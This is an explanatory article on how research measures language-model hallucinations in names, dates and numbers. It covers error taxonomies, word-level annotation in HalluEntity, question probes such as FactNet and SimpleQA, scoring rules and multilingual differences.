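# Names, dates and numbers in language model hallucinations, in English and other languages

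## Hallucinations, kinds of content and how errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. The term also covers statements that aren't supported by a document the user supplied. Many hallucinations appear in answers that are mostly right, and a common view is that the wrong part is usually a specific detail, such as a name, date, quantity or citation. Whether studies support that view depends a good deal on what researchers count as an error, how they sort the words of an answer, and which totals they use to calculate error rates.

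In an invented example, a user asks about Marie Curie and a model writes: "Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris in 1893. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Poincaré." The answer is correct except that Curie moved in 1891 and the third laureate was Henri Becquerel.

### Facts about the world and facts in a source

Both mistakes are factuality errors, meaning statements that conflict with facts about the world. If the user had instead pasted in a short biography that gave 1891 and Becquerel and asked for a summary, the same mistakes would also be faithfulness errors, meaning statements that conflict with the supplied text or that the text does not support. When the source is wrong, a statement can be one kind of error without being the other. If the biography had misprinted the year as 1893, a summary that repeated the misprint would make only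 a factuality error, while a summary that silently corrected it would make only a faithfulness error.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as the top level of its classification but defines faithfulness more broadly. Its faithfulness errors include ignoring an instruction, such as answering a question that the user wanted translated, and self-contradiction, such as two steps of a calculation that disagree.

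*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word came to have two meanings. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document didn't support, even a true one. "Hallucination" came to mean being wrong about the world only when models began answering questions without a document. Liu and colleagues give an example where the two meanings conflict. A passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when a user asks where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues propose that each study state what it treats as true, what the model could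 see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that it must, which would exclude an answer such as "I am not sure, but perhaps Poincaré". They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The distinction matters for names and dates because a model can avoid giving a wrong date by abstaining (declining to answer or saying that it does not know).

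Kim and colleagues also reword each question and vary the instructions and sampling settings to see whether the right answer ever appears. If one of these variants produced "Becquerel", the model evidently had access to the fact and failed to use it. If none did, the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. A single wrong surname therefore does not show that a model lacks the right one.

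### Sentences, atomic facts and spans

How wrong is the Curie answer? Both of its sentences contain an error, so at the level of sentences it is 100% wrong. At the level of words it is 8% wrong, since 2 of its 25 words are false. Between these lies the atomic fact, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. The Curie answer splits into roughly six:

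- Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris.
- She did so in 1893. (False)
- She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
- Pierre Curie shared it with her.
- Pierre was her husband.
- Henri Poincaré shared it with her. (False)

By this count, a third of the answer is wrong. Min and colleagues had good reason to score units smaller than a sentence. In biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023, a sentence held 4.4 atomic facts on average, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their score is the fraction of atomic facts that a chosen source (English Wikipedia, in their study) supports, averaged over the model's answers, excluding refusals. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of their requests and the older InstructGPT 99.5%, so the two models' scores cover somewhat different sets of people. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines an atomic fact in nearly the same way.

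However, splitting an answer into atomic facts rewrites it, so the location of the error is lost. To keep the location, annotators mark a span, a stretch of characters or words in the original answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use spans in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, and note that a span is often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. An error can also be longer than a name. In one legal answer, their method flagged "at his residence in San Diego", an invented detail that is more a claim than a name.

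### Sorting the content

To find out whether numbers or names go wrong more often than other words, researchers need a rule for what counts as a number or a name. One option is to use part-of-speech tags, which label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A widely used set, Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, has separate tags for proper nouns and numerals. These tags depend more on a word's form than on what it refers to. Under the project's guidance, the 7 in "Windows 7" is a numeral, while "DC-10" is a proper noun.

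A named entity is a person, organisation, place, work or other thing with a proper name, and software can find and tag such names in running text. Some tag sets cover only names. CoNLL-2003, an English news dataset, has four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. OntoNotes, a larger collection, also tags dates, times, money, percentages, quantities and plain numbers, as *Fast and Accurate Entity Recognition with Iterated Dilated Convolutions* (2017) lists them. (That paper counts 19 types in OntoNotes; *GPT-NER* (2023) counts 18.) So a finding that models get "named entities" wrong more often may or may not include years, depending on the tag set.

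Hallucination researchers use the word "entity" even more broadly. Obeso and colleagues include dates and citations. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) counts any meaningful unit of text as an entity, even "strategic thinking".

Another approach is to classify the questions rather than the answers. "When was the Nokia 3510 phone announced?" calls for a date, so a wrong reply counts as a date error and nobody has to tag words. The model also can't leave out the date, as it could in a free-form biography. However, short questions show little about the mix of details a model would include in longer text of its own.

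### Error taxonomies

Tags apply to all words, right and wrong, while an error taxonomy classifies only the mistakes. Other researchers have often borrowed the taxonomy in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024). Its six classes are usually called the FAVA classes, after an error-finding model the same team built, and the paper illustrates them with the footballer Lionel Messi.

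| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One entity is incorrect, and changing it makes the sentence true | Messi's birthday is June 12 (it is June 24) |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective gives the wrong relationship | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) |
| Contradictory | Evidence contradicts the full statement, and no small edit repairs it | Messi never captained Argentina |
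| Invented | The statement concerns something that does not exist | Messi's famous "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | The statement is an opinion without general validity | Messi is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | The statement is factual, but web searches neither support nor contradict it | Messi sings for his family in his free time |

The example for "entity" is a date, so a reader who takes "entity error" to mean a wrong name would misread any figure that uses these classes. Mishra and colleagues also exclude numerical reasoning errors from their scope, so a wrong sum has no class of its own.

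The error types are also hard to tell apart. Two trained annotators read each answer, and they agreed on whether a sentence contained an error in 75.1% of cases, but on the exact type in only 60.3%. *PFME* (2024) criticises the invented, subjective and unverifiable classes in particular for lacking standard criteria. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) made the same criticism in *FRED*, where they adapted the scheme to financial documents. They merged those three classes into one and added temporal and numerical classes, which take dates and amounts out of the entity class. When they asked language models to insert errors and label them, several models still labelled a changed year as an entity error.

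Other schemes cut elsewhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, expressly list dates under entity errors, along with persons, locations and objects. Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have a class called "numeric nuisance" for dates, ages and sums of money. Their example of a wrong president, Barack Obama in place of Joe Biden during the war in Ukraine, goes under "time wrap", a class for mixed-up periods. Mishra and colleagues' definitions would make it an entity error. The two mistakes in the Curie answer fare no better:

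| Scheme | "1893" | "Poincaré" |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Dependencies tags | numeral | proper noun |
| CoNLL-2003 tags | none | person |
| OntoNotes tags | date | person |
| Mishra and colleagues | entity | entity |
| Li and colleagues | entity | entity |
| Tan and colleagues | temporal | entity |
| Rawte and colleagues | numeric nuisance | no clear match |

### Error rates and shares of errors

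Suppose annotators check a text of 1,000 words, 100 of which are numbers, and find errors in 30 of the numbers and 90 of the other words. Numbers account for 25% of the 120 errors, but their error rate is 30%, compared with 10% for the other words. The error rate, rather than the share of errors, is the relevant measure of how far a reader can trust a number in the text.

Numbers' share of the errors can also change when the model stays the same. If a task calls for 400 numbers in 1,000 words, the same model, at the same error rates, will write 120 wrong numbers and 60 other wrong words, so numbers now make up 67% of the errors.

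Mishra and colleagues had annotators mark errors in answers by ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5 version of March 2023) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The main text of their paper puts entity errors at 48.3% of the total, but an appendix table puts them at 28.4%, behind unverifiable statements at 40.3%. Neither figure comes with a count of the correct entities in the same answers, so neither can show that entities are wrong more often than other content.

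Li and colleagues use two hallucination rates. The first is the fraction of false statements in each response, averaged over all responses. The second is the fraction of responses with at least one false statement, which rises with response length. If each statement had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the rest, a response with 20 statements would contain an error 64% of the time.

Studies also differ in how they count statements that can't be checked. Li and colleagues count only statements that their checking model, GPT-4, labels false, and leave out those it marks as unknown. Obeso and colleagues count statements labeled "insufficient information" as hallucinated. So a citation that can't be found online could count as an error in the second study but be left out of the first.

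The choice of prompts also affects the measured error rate. To build their test, Li and colleagues kept questions on which three ChatGPT answers diverged, because those were the most likely to produce hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues told models to supply as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Both choices make sense for studying errors, but neither shows how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

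In some test sets, researchers deliberately inserted the errors into correct text. Natural errors, by contrast, arise when a model tries to answer. With inserted errors, researchers know the right answer in advance. Obeso and colleagues used 904 inserted errors to check their labelling method, which caught 729. But the frequency of each type of inserted error depends on how researchers insert them. The procedure Tan and colleagues used for their financial data produced 30.8% temporal errors and 20.0% numerical errors. Relation errors make up 19.9% of the errors that Mishra and colleagues inserted for training, but only 4.7% of the natural ones they found in ChatGPT's answers.

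### Two meanings of "trigger"

When writers say that names and numbers "trigger" hallucinations, they may mean that these are the parts of the output that turn out wrong, like "1893" in the Curie answer. They may instead mean that something in the prompt, the text the user types, makes an error more likely anywhere in the reply. For example, if a user asks what year Curie discovered penicillin, the false detail is in the question, and any year the model gives will be wrong.

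Rawte and colleagues built their dataset around the second sense. They gave 15 models New York Times tweets, which they treated as true, and false claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, including one that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married. Evidence for one sense is not evidence for the other, because a long number in a question might lead a model to misstate a cause, and a model can give a wrong date in response to a question that contains no numbers.

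### Languages and study designs

Most of this vocabulary comes from work on English, a high-resource language, which means it has a great deal of digital text for training. Low-resource languages have little. Researchers may classify languages by the amount of web text, the size of the language's Wikipedia or the supply of labelled datasets, so a language can count as low-resource in one study but not in another. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but little text online. Low-resource languages also have fewer tools for sorting content. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024) brings together named-entity datasets in more than 50 languages, but the version with a common core of types keeps only persons, organisations and locations, so researchers cannot use it to compare dates or quantities.

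Researchers use quite different designs to study where errors fall. In annotation studies, people or models mark the wrong words in free answers. Other researchers sort questions by type of answer and compare accuracy, or alter a detail in the prompt and record the effect on the reply. Theorists examine why facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be hard for a model that learns from patterns. In detector tests, researchers measure how well software finds wrong names and numbers, whether these occurred naturally or were inserted. Studies of summaries, reports and translations measure the output's faithfulness to a source. Records of real use, such as court filings with invented citations, document errors that reached other people, but usually lack a count of the details that were right. Multilingual studies repeat some of these designs across languages, but differences in the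 test material can look like differences in the model.

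## Word-level annotation of answers in English

To compare the error rates of names, numbers and ordinary words, researchers need a label for every word of an answer, including the correct ones. Yeh and colleagues produced such labels for 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. They built the dataset, HalluEntity, to test whether a model's uncertainty about each word reveals its errors, but they also counted which kinds of words were wrong. Names, numbers and common nouns all had high error rates. Part of the gap between specific details and other words comes from the labelling rules.

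### From atomic facts to labelled words

Yeh and colleagues reused biographies that Min and colleagues had already fact-checked. Min and colleagues had asked ChatGPT about 183 people and labelled each atomic fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using the person's Wikipedia page as the reference. Yeh and colleagues dropped 26 refusals and treated both unsupported and irrelevant facts as false. Irrelevant facts made up 8.3% of the total.

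The labeller then traces each false fact back to particular words. One biography contains the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia". It yields one atomic fact about the date, which is true, and another about the town, which is false. Both facts contain "He was born", so those words can't make the second one false. The date and the town take the labels of their respective facts, so the date counts as correct and the town as hallucinated. The rest of the sentence counts as correct. Pronouns and neutral words such as "in" and "on" count as correct by rule. When a false fact has no similarly worded fact to compare it with, the labeller marks the most informative units in the sentence as false and the rest as correct.

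GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied these rules using two examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers then checked and corrected its output. The dataset has 18,785 units, averaging 1.63 words each. They range from single words such as "is" to phrases such as "his roles in soap operas". About 15% of the units are false.

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, reports the same error rates. Its main example is now the actor Lanny Flaherty, whose nationality ChatGPT got right but whose birth date it got wrong. The Ramos Mejia sentence remains in an appendix.

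The researchers also checked the labels by having GPT-4o label a random subset three times. It did not always divide the text into the same units, and the overlap between the sets was 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the units matched, the labels nearly always did too, with a kappa of 0.984 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers' corrections changed little, with a kappa of 0.940 between GPT-4o's labels and the corrected ones.

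These figures measure how reliably the labels were transferred from facts to words. They are weaker evidence that the original labels were right, because the checkers could see those labels. According to the journal version, Wikipedia omits some true facts about people, so the original data may list some true statements as unsupported. When GPT-4o marked a unit as true, contradicting the original label, the researchers searched Google and changed the label if necessary. A true detail that was absent from Wikipedia and not marked as true by GPT-4o would still count as an error. This is probably more likely for an obscure birthplace than for a person's occupation, and would make small details look less accurate than they are.

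### Error rates by kind of word

Yeh and colleagues tagged each word with spaCy, a language-processing program, and worked out how often each kind of word fell inside a false unit. The last column of the table below shows their error rate for each kind of word multiplied by how common that kind is.

| Kind of word | Words per 1,000 | Error rate | Wrong words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 44 | 36.2% | 16 |
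| Common nouns | 175 | 33.6% | 59 |
| Proper nouns | 183 | 30.9% | 57 |
| Adjectives | 71 | 28.9% | 21 |
| Adpositions, such as "in" and "of" | 151 | 11.7% | 18 |

Numbers have the highest error rate but account for the fewest wrong words of the five categories, even fewer than adpositions. Correcting every number in these biographies would therefore leave most of the errors.

The lead of numbers over common nouns is also less certain than it looks. The dataset has roughly 30,000 words, of which about 1,350 are numbers. Even if each number were right or wrong independently of the others, the margin of error on 36.2% would be about 2.6 percentage points either way, as large as the gap between numbers and common nouns. But the numbers aren't independent, because a full date is treated as a single unit. If "March 9, 1941" is false, every word in it is counted as false, even if ChatGPT had the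 right year. SpaCy normally tags "March" as a proper noun and "9" and "1941" as numbers, so one wrong date adds two wrong numbers and a wrong proper noun to the count.

The same effect explains why the error rates in the table look high even though only 15% of the dataset's units are false. False units tend to be longer than true ones, and by the paper's figures, somewhat more than 20% of all words are in false units.

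Yeh and colleagues also used spaCy's named-entity tags, which cover dates and quantities as well as names. Words outside any named entity make up 73.8% of the text and have an error rate of 18.2%. The rate for named entities is nearly double that and often exceeds 30%, depending on the type. (The paper describes named entities as a third of the words, but the 73.8% figure implies 26.2%.) Person names have the lowest rate of any type, 13.4%, which is also lower than the rate for words outside named entities.

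### Names compared with other informative words

The 18.2% average includes function words such as "the", "he" and "was", which the labelling rules almost always count as correct. These words can be wrong only when they belong to a longer false unit, as "in" would if "his roles in soap operas" were false. Their low error rate follows largely from the method and shows little about ChatGPT. The gap between 18.2% and more than 30% therefore does not by itself show that models know the general story and get the names and dates wrong.

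It is fairer to compare names with other words that carry information. Common nouns and adjectives together make up about a quarter of the text, and their error rate is 32%, much the same as for named entities. The groups overlap a little, since spaCy also tags adjectives such as "American" as named entities. In one of the two examples given to GPT-4o, ChatGPT described Marianne McAndrew as "an American actress and singer", and the labels mark both "American" and "singer" as false. A wrong occupation misinforms the reader as much as a wrong birthplace does, even though it involves no name or number.

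However, the prompts asked for a biography of a named person, so ChatGPT could copy that person's name from the question. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this is why person names had a low error rate. The rate for the other people in a biography, such as spouses, colleagues and co-stars, must be higher than the overall 13.4%. If half of the words in person names belonged to the subject and were all correct, the rate for the other half would be 26.8%.

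Copied names also lower the error rate for proper nouns. If one proper noun in five were part of the subject's name, the rest would have an error rate of about 39%, compared with 33.6% for common nouns. The published figures don't separate the subject's name from other names, so the near-tie between proper and common nouns may hide a real difference. The figures support the claim that informative words in these biographies were wrong about a third of the time, but they don't show whether a name the model had to supply itself was more likely to be wrong than an occupation or an award.

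The rule about informative words can also lead labellers to mark the wrong word. In an invented example, a biography says that someone "founded the museum" when she only directed it. The mistake is in the verb, but a labeller looking for the most informative unit might mark "the museum" instead. To the extent that the labels depend on this rule, they can't independently confirm that errors occur in informative words.

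### Position in the sentence

Error rates also rise steeply through a sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words were wrong, 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. This could be the same pattern, because biographical sentences usually put their details at the end. One sentence in the dataset, about a local politician, opens with "He", which can't be wrong under the annotation rules, and closes with "Mayor in 1988".

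Broad word classes can't explain the whole rise, though. If each class had the same error rate everywhere in a sentence (33.6% for common nouns, for example), the last six words could reach 36% only if nearly all of them were numbers, because no other major class has a rate that high. But sentence endings also contain many nouns and prepositions, so words of the same class must be wrong more often late in a sentence than early.

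At least two explanations remain. The first is that position matters only because different kinds of nouns appear in different places. A proper noun at the start of a sentence is often the subject's own name, while one at the end is more likely to be a town, an employer or a film.

The other explanation is that a poor word choice early in a sentence may force a false ending, because a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't go back. Li and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of ChatGPT completions that start from nearly identical openings. One pair concerns how Roman numerals indicate subtraction. When the opening ended with "a smaller value", ChatGPT correctly continued that the smaller value goes before a larger one. When the researchers changed "smaller" to "larger", ChatGPT wrote that the larger value goes before the smaller one, which is false,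 though "after" would have been correct. They present only one pair for each of five subject areas, so the examples show that early words can lead to later errors but not how often they do.

Neither version of the HalluEntity paper gives error rates by word class and position together. A useful test would compare the same kind of detail in different places, such as the year in "In 1988 he became mayor" and in "He became mayor in 1988". A higher error rate at the end would suggest that position has an effect of its own, while equal rates would make the content of the detail the more likely explanation. Because dates and places tend to come late, position may account for part of their high error rates.

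### Errors with no wrong name or number

HalluEntity has a label for each word but doesn't distinguish kinds of mistake. Two older annotation projects classified mistakes by kind, and both found or defined many that a check of names and numbers would miss.

Mishra and colleagues gave two figures, 48.3% and 28.4%, for the share of errors that were entity errors, a class that includes wrong dates. Much of the gap may come from unverifiable statements, which make up 40.3% of the errors behind the lower figure. Excluding them would raise that figure to 47.6%. By either figure, entity errors were less than half of the total. Most of the others were contradicted statements, inventions, opinions or unverifiable statements. Relation errors were a small minority.

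In HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues counted unsupported facts as false, so the nouns, names and dates in a claim that Mishra and colleagues would call unverifiable could be counted as wrong. The high error rate for details may therefore come partly from details that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

Li and colleagues had people label 1,000 ChatGPT answers, about 200 from each of five subject areas. Two labellers and a checker first decided whether each answer was relevant to the question, then assigned one of six error types to its statements. The last column of the table shows what a word-level label could mark in each example.

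| Type | Example | What a word-level label could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Nokia announced the 3510 phone in October 2002 (it was March) | The date |
| Relation | The human body contains more calcium than oxygen | "more", since both elements are real |
| Incompleteness | A list of eight book titles when the user asked for ten | Nothing |
| Outdatedness | France won the 2022 World Cup (it won in 2018) | "France", a correct name for the earlier tournament |
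| Overclaim | The only way to lose weight is to exercise | "only" |
| Unverifiability | A book title that no search can find | The title, if unsupported text counts as false |

A word-level error rate leaves out omissions, because they contain no wrong words. In the relation and overclaim examples, every noun could appear in a correct sentence. A word-level count will therefore tend to favour the view that errors occur in details.

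The human labels were well suited to measuring how common each type was, but the paper's main text instead uses them to check GPT-4's judgments of whether statements were true. Agreement ranged from 91.5% to 94.7%, depending on the subject. The main text reports error rates by model and subject area, but not by type.

Those rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. On average, 3.6% of the statements in a ChatGPT answer were false in biomedicine, against 13.2% for general questions drawn from Wikipedia. This almost fourfold difference is larger than the one between numbers and adpositions in HalluEntity. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, a much weaker model, the rate ranged from 11.1% in science to 32.6% on the general questions. All of these figures are higher than in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues had selected questions that were difficult for ChatGPT.

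Errors also varied with how familiar the subject was. Li and colleagues took the 5,000 Wikipedia titles that appear most often in Wikipedia's text, sorted them into ten groups by frequency, and asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat to introduce 1,000 of them. Both models made the fewest errors on the most frequent group, which accounted for over 85% of the mentions.

HalluEntity's biographies are similarly uneven in accuracy. Fewer than 10% of the units were false in 54 of them, and more than 20% were false in 44. The error rates by word class are calculated from all 157 biographies together, so the worst ones supply a disproportionate number of the wrong words. If those were mostly about obscure people, the rates would poorly reflect what ChatGPT wrote about famous people. Other kinds of writing could also have errors in different word classes. An explanation of a chemical process, for example,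 would contain fewer birthplaces and more statements about causes.

### Annotations of newer models

Labelling every word by hand is slow. In early 2024, Mishra and colleagues found it hard to get ChatGPT to find and correct errors of each type through prompting alone, so they trained a smaller model on text with inserted errors. By 2025, Obeso and colleagues gave most of the labelling to Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search. It read an answer, picked out people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and searched for evidence on each one.

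They used it to annotate answers from five models released in 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Small. The prompts were more varied than HalluEntity's and included questions on a thousand narrow topics in law, medicine, science and other fields, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about well-known American court cases.

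The dataset has about 25,000 samples for training alone, but its design limits what it can show about where errors occur. Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to check names, dates, numbers and citations, so most other words have no label. Researchers could use the data to compare errors in dates and organisation names, but not to compare either with errors in common nouns. Obeso and colleagues chose this focus partly because they think false claims typically contain a fabricated or misused entity. The annotations can't test this assumption because they were designed around it.

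Dates, people and organisations were the most common types of entity in Llama 3.1's answers, followed by plain numbers, places and percentages. The many dates are unsurprising, since the prompts asked for them. These counts include all the details that Claude checked, both right and wrong, so they don't show how often the dates were false.

The lengths of the marked spans suggest that errors can extend beyond single names. Half were no longer than five tokens, but one in ten had 13 or more. Obeso and colleagues found that the long spans often arose when Claude couldn't trace a mistake to one name or number. In one such span, Llama 3.1 wrote that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and the senator are both real, so if the statement is false, the error is in the actions it attributes to them. Obeso and colleagues list such errors as the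 core limitation of a method that looks for false entities.

Other researchers could use the released annotations to work out an error rate for each type of detail, but they would have to allow for mistakes in the labels. A human annotator who checked 50 spans agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In the test with inserted errors, Claude caught about four in five but also flagged 15.8% of the correct details as false.

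False alarms at that level would make real differences between types look smaller. Suppose that 5% of the names and 20% of the dates in a set of answers were wrong, and that Claude's accuracy was the same as in the test. It would flag about 19% of the names and 29% of the dates, so the rate for dates would appear to be about one and a half times the rate for names, instead of four times. Differences could also be exaggerated, because Claude's accuracy may vary by type. For example, the page range of a journal article may be harder to find online than a famous organisation. Since unverifiable details count as hallucinated in this dataset, the measured rate for citations could be too high.

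## Questions grouped by the type of answer

Person names had the lowest error rate in the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled, but ChatGPT could copy many of those names from the prompt. Short questions avoid this problem because the model has to supply the detail itself. Researchers sample known facts, ask for one detail about each, and group the questions by whether the answer is a date, a person, a quantity or a place. They then compare the fraction of wrong answers in each group, which is the error rate for that type of detail.

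### The FactNet probe

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, collected 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and linked most of them to supporting passages in Wikipedia. They tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, on 2,000 of these facts. The sample had 500 facts of each type: temporal (dates and periods), relational (people and organisations), quantity (measurements) and geographic (locations).

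Each fact consists of a subject, a property and a value, such as Albert Einstein, date of birth and 14 March 1879. From this, Shen and colleagues made the question "When was Albert Einstein born?" The models had no documents to consult. Before comparing an answer with the value in Wikidata, the researchers converted date formats and units and allowed for alternative names. They give results by type for GPT-4o on English facts:

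| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relational | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantity | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Geographic | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o got dates wrong twice as often as quantities and nearly three times as often as places. It was almost as unreliable on people and organisations as on dates, when it could not copy their names from the question. The probe has no questions about causes, occupations or events, so its results can be used to rank kinds of detail but not to tell whether details go wrong more often than other content.

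Chance could easily explain the gap between temporal and relational facts, or between quantities and places, but not the gap between the two pairs. Shen and colleagues divided the sample equally among three groups of languages, so the English results may cover only about 167 facts of each type. The margin of error on the temporal rate would then be about 7 percentage points either way.

The totals are also slightly inconsistent. The four error rates average 23.8%, but the reported overall rate is 22.4%. Refusals don't explain the difference, because leaving them out would raise the average to 24.4%. The English sample may have contained somewhat more places and quantities than dates and names, although Shen and colleagues describe the types as equal in number.

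A bigger concern is that the question types may involve different subjects. A separate audit by Shen and colleagues uses the same type names, with spouses, parents and children as the relational properties and elevation, area and height as the quantities. If the probe used similar properties, many of its relational questions asked about family members, who tend to be obscure, while its quantity questions asked about mountains, lakes and buildings with their own encyclopedia entries. Some questions about children would also have several right answers, of which Wikidata's value is only one. Birth dates and birthplaces would make a fairer comparison because both concern the same people, but the published results don't report them separately.

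Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by what seemed to have gone wrong:

| Kind of mistake | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Entity confusion, such as mixing up related entities with similar names | 34% |
| Date substitution, such as giving a date of death as the date of birth | 28% |
| Value distortion, a wrong number with the right unit | 24% |
| Other, including invented values with no clear source | 14% |

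These shares of errors depend on asking equal numbers of each type of question, but they suggest that most mistakes were real names or dates attached to the wrong subject or event. A reader who checked only that a person existed, or that something happened on a given date, would miss many of them.

The last part of the probe compares facts associated with high-resource languages (Tier 1) and lower-resource languages (Tiers 2 and 3). The error rates exclude refusals, which never exceeded 3.5%.

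| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

Shen and colleagues built the questions from English labels, so the doubling of GPT-4o's errors doesn't show that it makes twice as many when people use it in a low-resource language. The rise could simply mean that training text mentions the subjects of Tier 3 facts less often. The probe also has no breakdown by type for Tiers 2 and 3, so it doesn't show whether dates are still the weakest type there.

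### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA is a much more widely used set of questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues developed it at OpenAI and described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut it to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and ambiguous questions, correcting some answers and balancing the answer types. The mix of answer types for the original comes from Wei and colleagues. The mix for the shorter version comes from a page by the research group Epoch AI, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*, about its own use of the test.

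| Answer type | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 32.8% | 22% |
| Person | 24.1% | 20% |
| Number | 15.3% | 19% |
| Place | 9.9% | 15% |
| Other | 18.0% | 25% |

The large share of dates in SimpleQA reflects what its human writers chose to ask. Dates suit the benchmark's rules well, since a founding date has one answer and doesn't change. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, about 8% of the date questions. A model that had learned a list of these founding dates would look noticeably better at dates.

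Neither paper reports accuracy by answer type, and such figures would be hard to interpret because the writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Suppose models can easily answer 90% of the place questions that people think of, but only 50% of the date questions. The writers would throw out most of the easy questions in both groups, and the remaining place questions might be about as hard as the remaining date questions. The filter could hide a real difference between types. It certainly raises the overall error rate, which for GPT-4o was 60.8% on SimpleQA, compared with 22.4% in the FactNet probe's first tier.

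The mix of answer types in a test also affects a model's total score. A model with GPT-4o's error rates from the FactNet probe would get 27.6% of the dates, people, numbers and places in SimpleQA wrong, but only 24.9% of those in SimpleQA Verified. It would seem almost three points better on the newer test because that test has fewer dates and names.

### Near misses and lucky guesses

Some types of answer are easier to guess than others. Suppose a model has learned only that someone with a Polish surname was active around 1910. It can guess that the person was born in Poland and will often be right. To guess the full date of birth, it has to choose from more than 3,600 days in the 1880s alone. A model can therefore have a lower error rate for places than for dates without having learned more places.

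Within a type, questions are also harder when they require a more precise answer. A year is easier to give than a full date, and a country is easier than a village. People also give answers that aren't precise enough. When a third person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions as a check, 41 answers were wrong, including seven that were incomplete, such as a year when the question also asked for the month. A fairer test would match the questions for difficulty, for example by comparing years with cities or by offering the same number of plausible choices for each type.

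Researchers also define the answer types differently. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses four classes (numerical, location, human and entity), and its numerical class includes both dates and quantities. Dates and quantities had very different error rates in the FactNet probe. Combining them in equal numbers gives an error rate of 25.4%, which is lower than the rates for people and organisations. A reader who saw only the combined figure would conclude that names were the main problem.

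### How strictly the answers are scored

SimpleQA's grader is a language model whose instructions treat names, numbers and dates differently. The grader should accept a misspelled name if it is clearly the same name, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". A number has to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120k, 115k is correct and 113k is wrong. The instructions make no exception for a date that is off by a day.

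The rule for numbers can be very harsh when the reference answer is precise. According to the reference, 2,111,578 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model answered 2,111,532, and the original grader marked it wrong because it was off by 46. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an acceptable range for each number. Small counts still have to match exactly, but the margin is about 1% for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones.

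On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, which amounts to about 20 more correct answers. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, and the two are almost the same for this model because it attempts nearly every question. Only the 200 or so number questions had new ranges, so Gemini's accuracy on them must have risen by roughly 10 percentage points with no change in the model. Dates got no such range, although the new rules allow a day either way on the length of an Indian chief justice's tenure.

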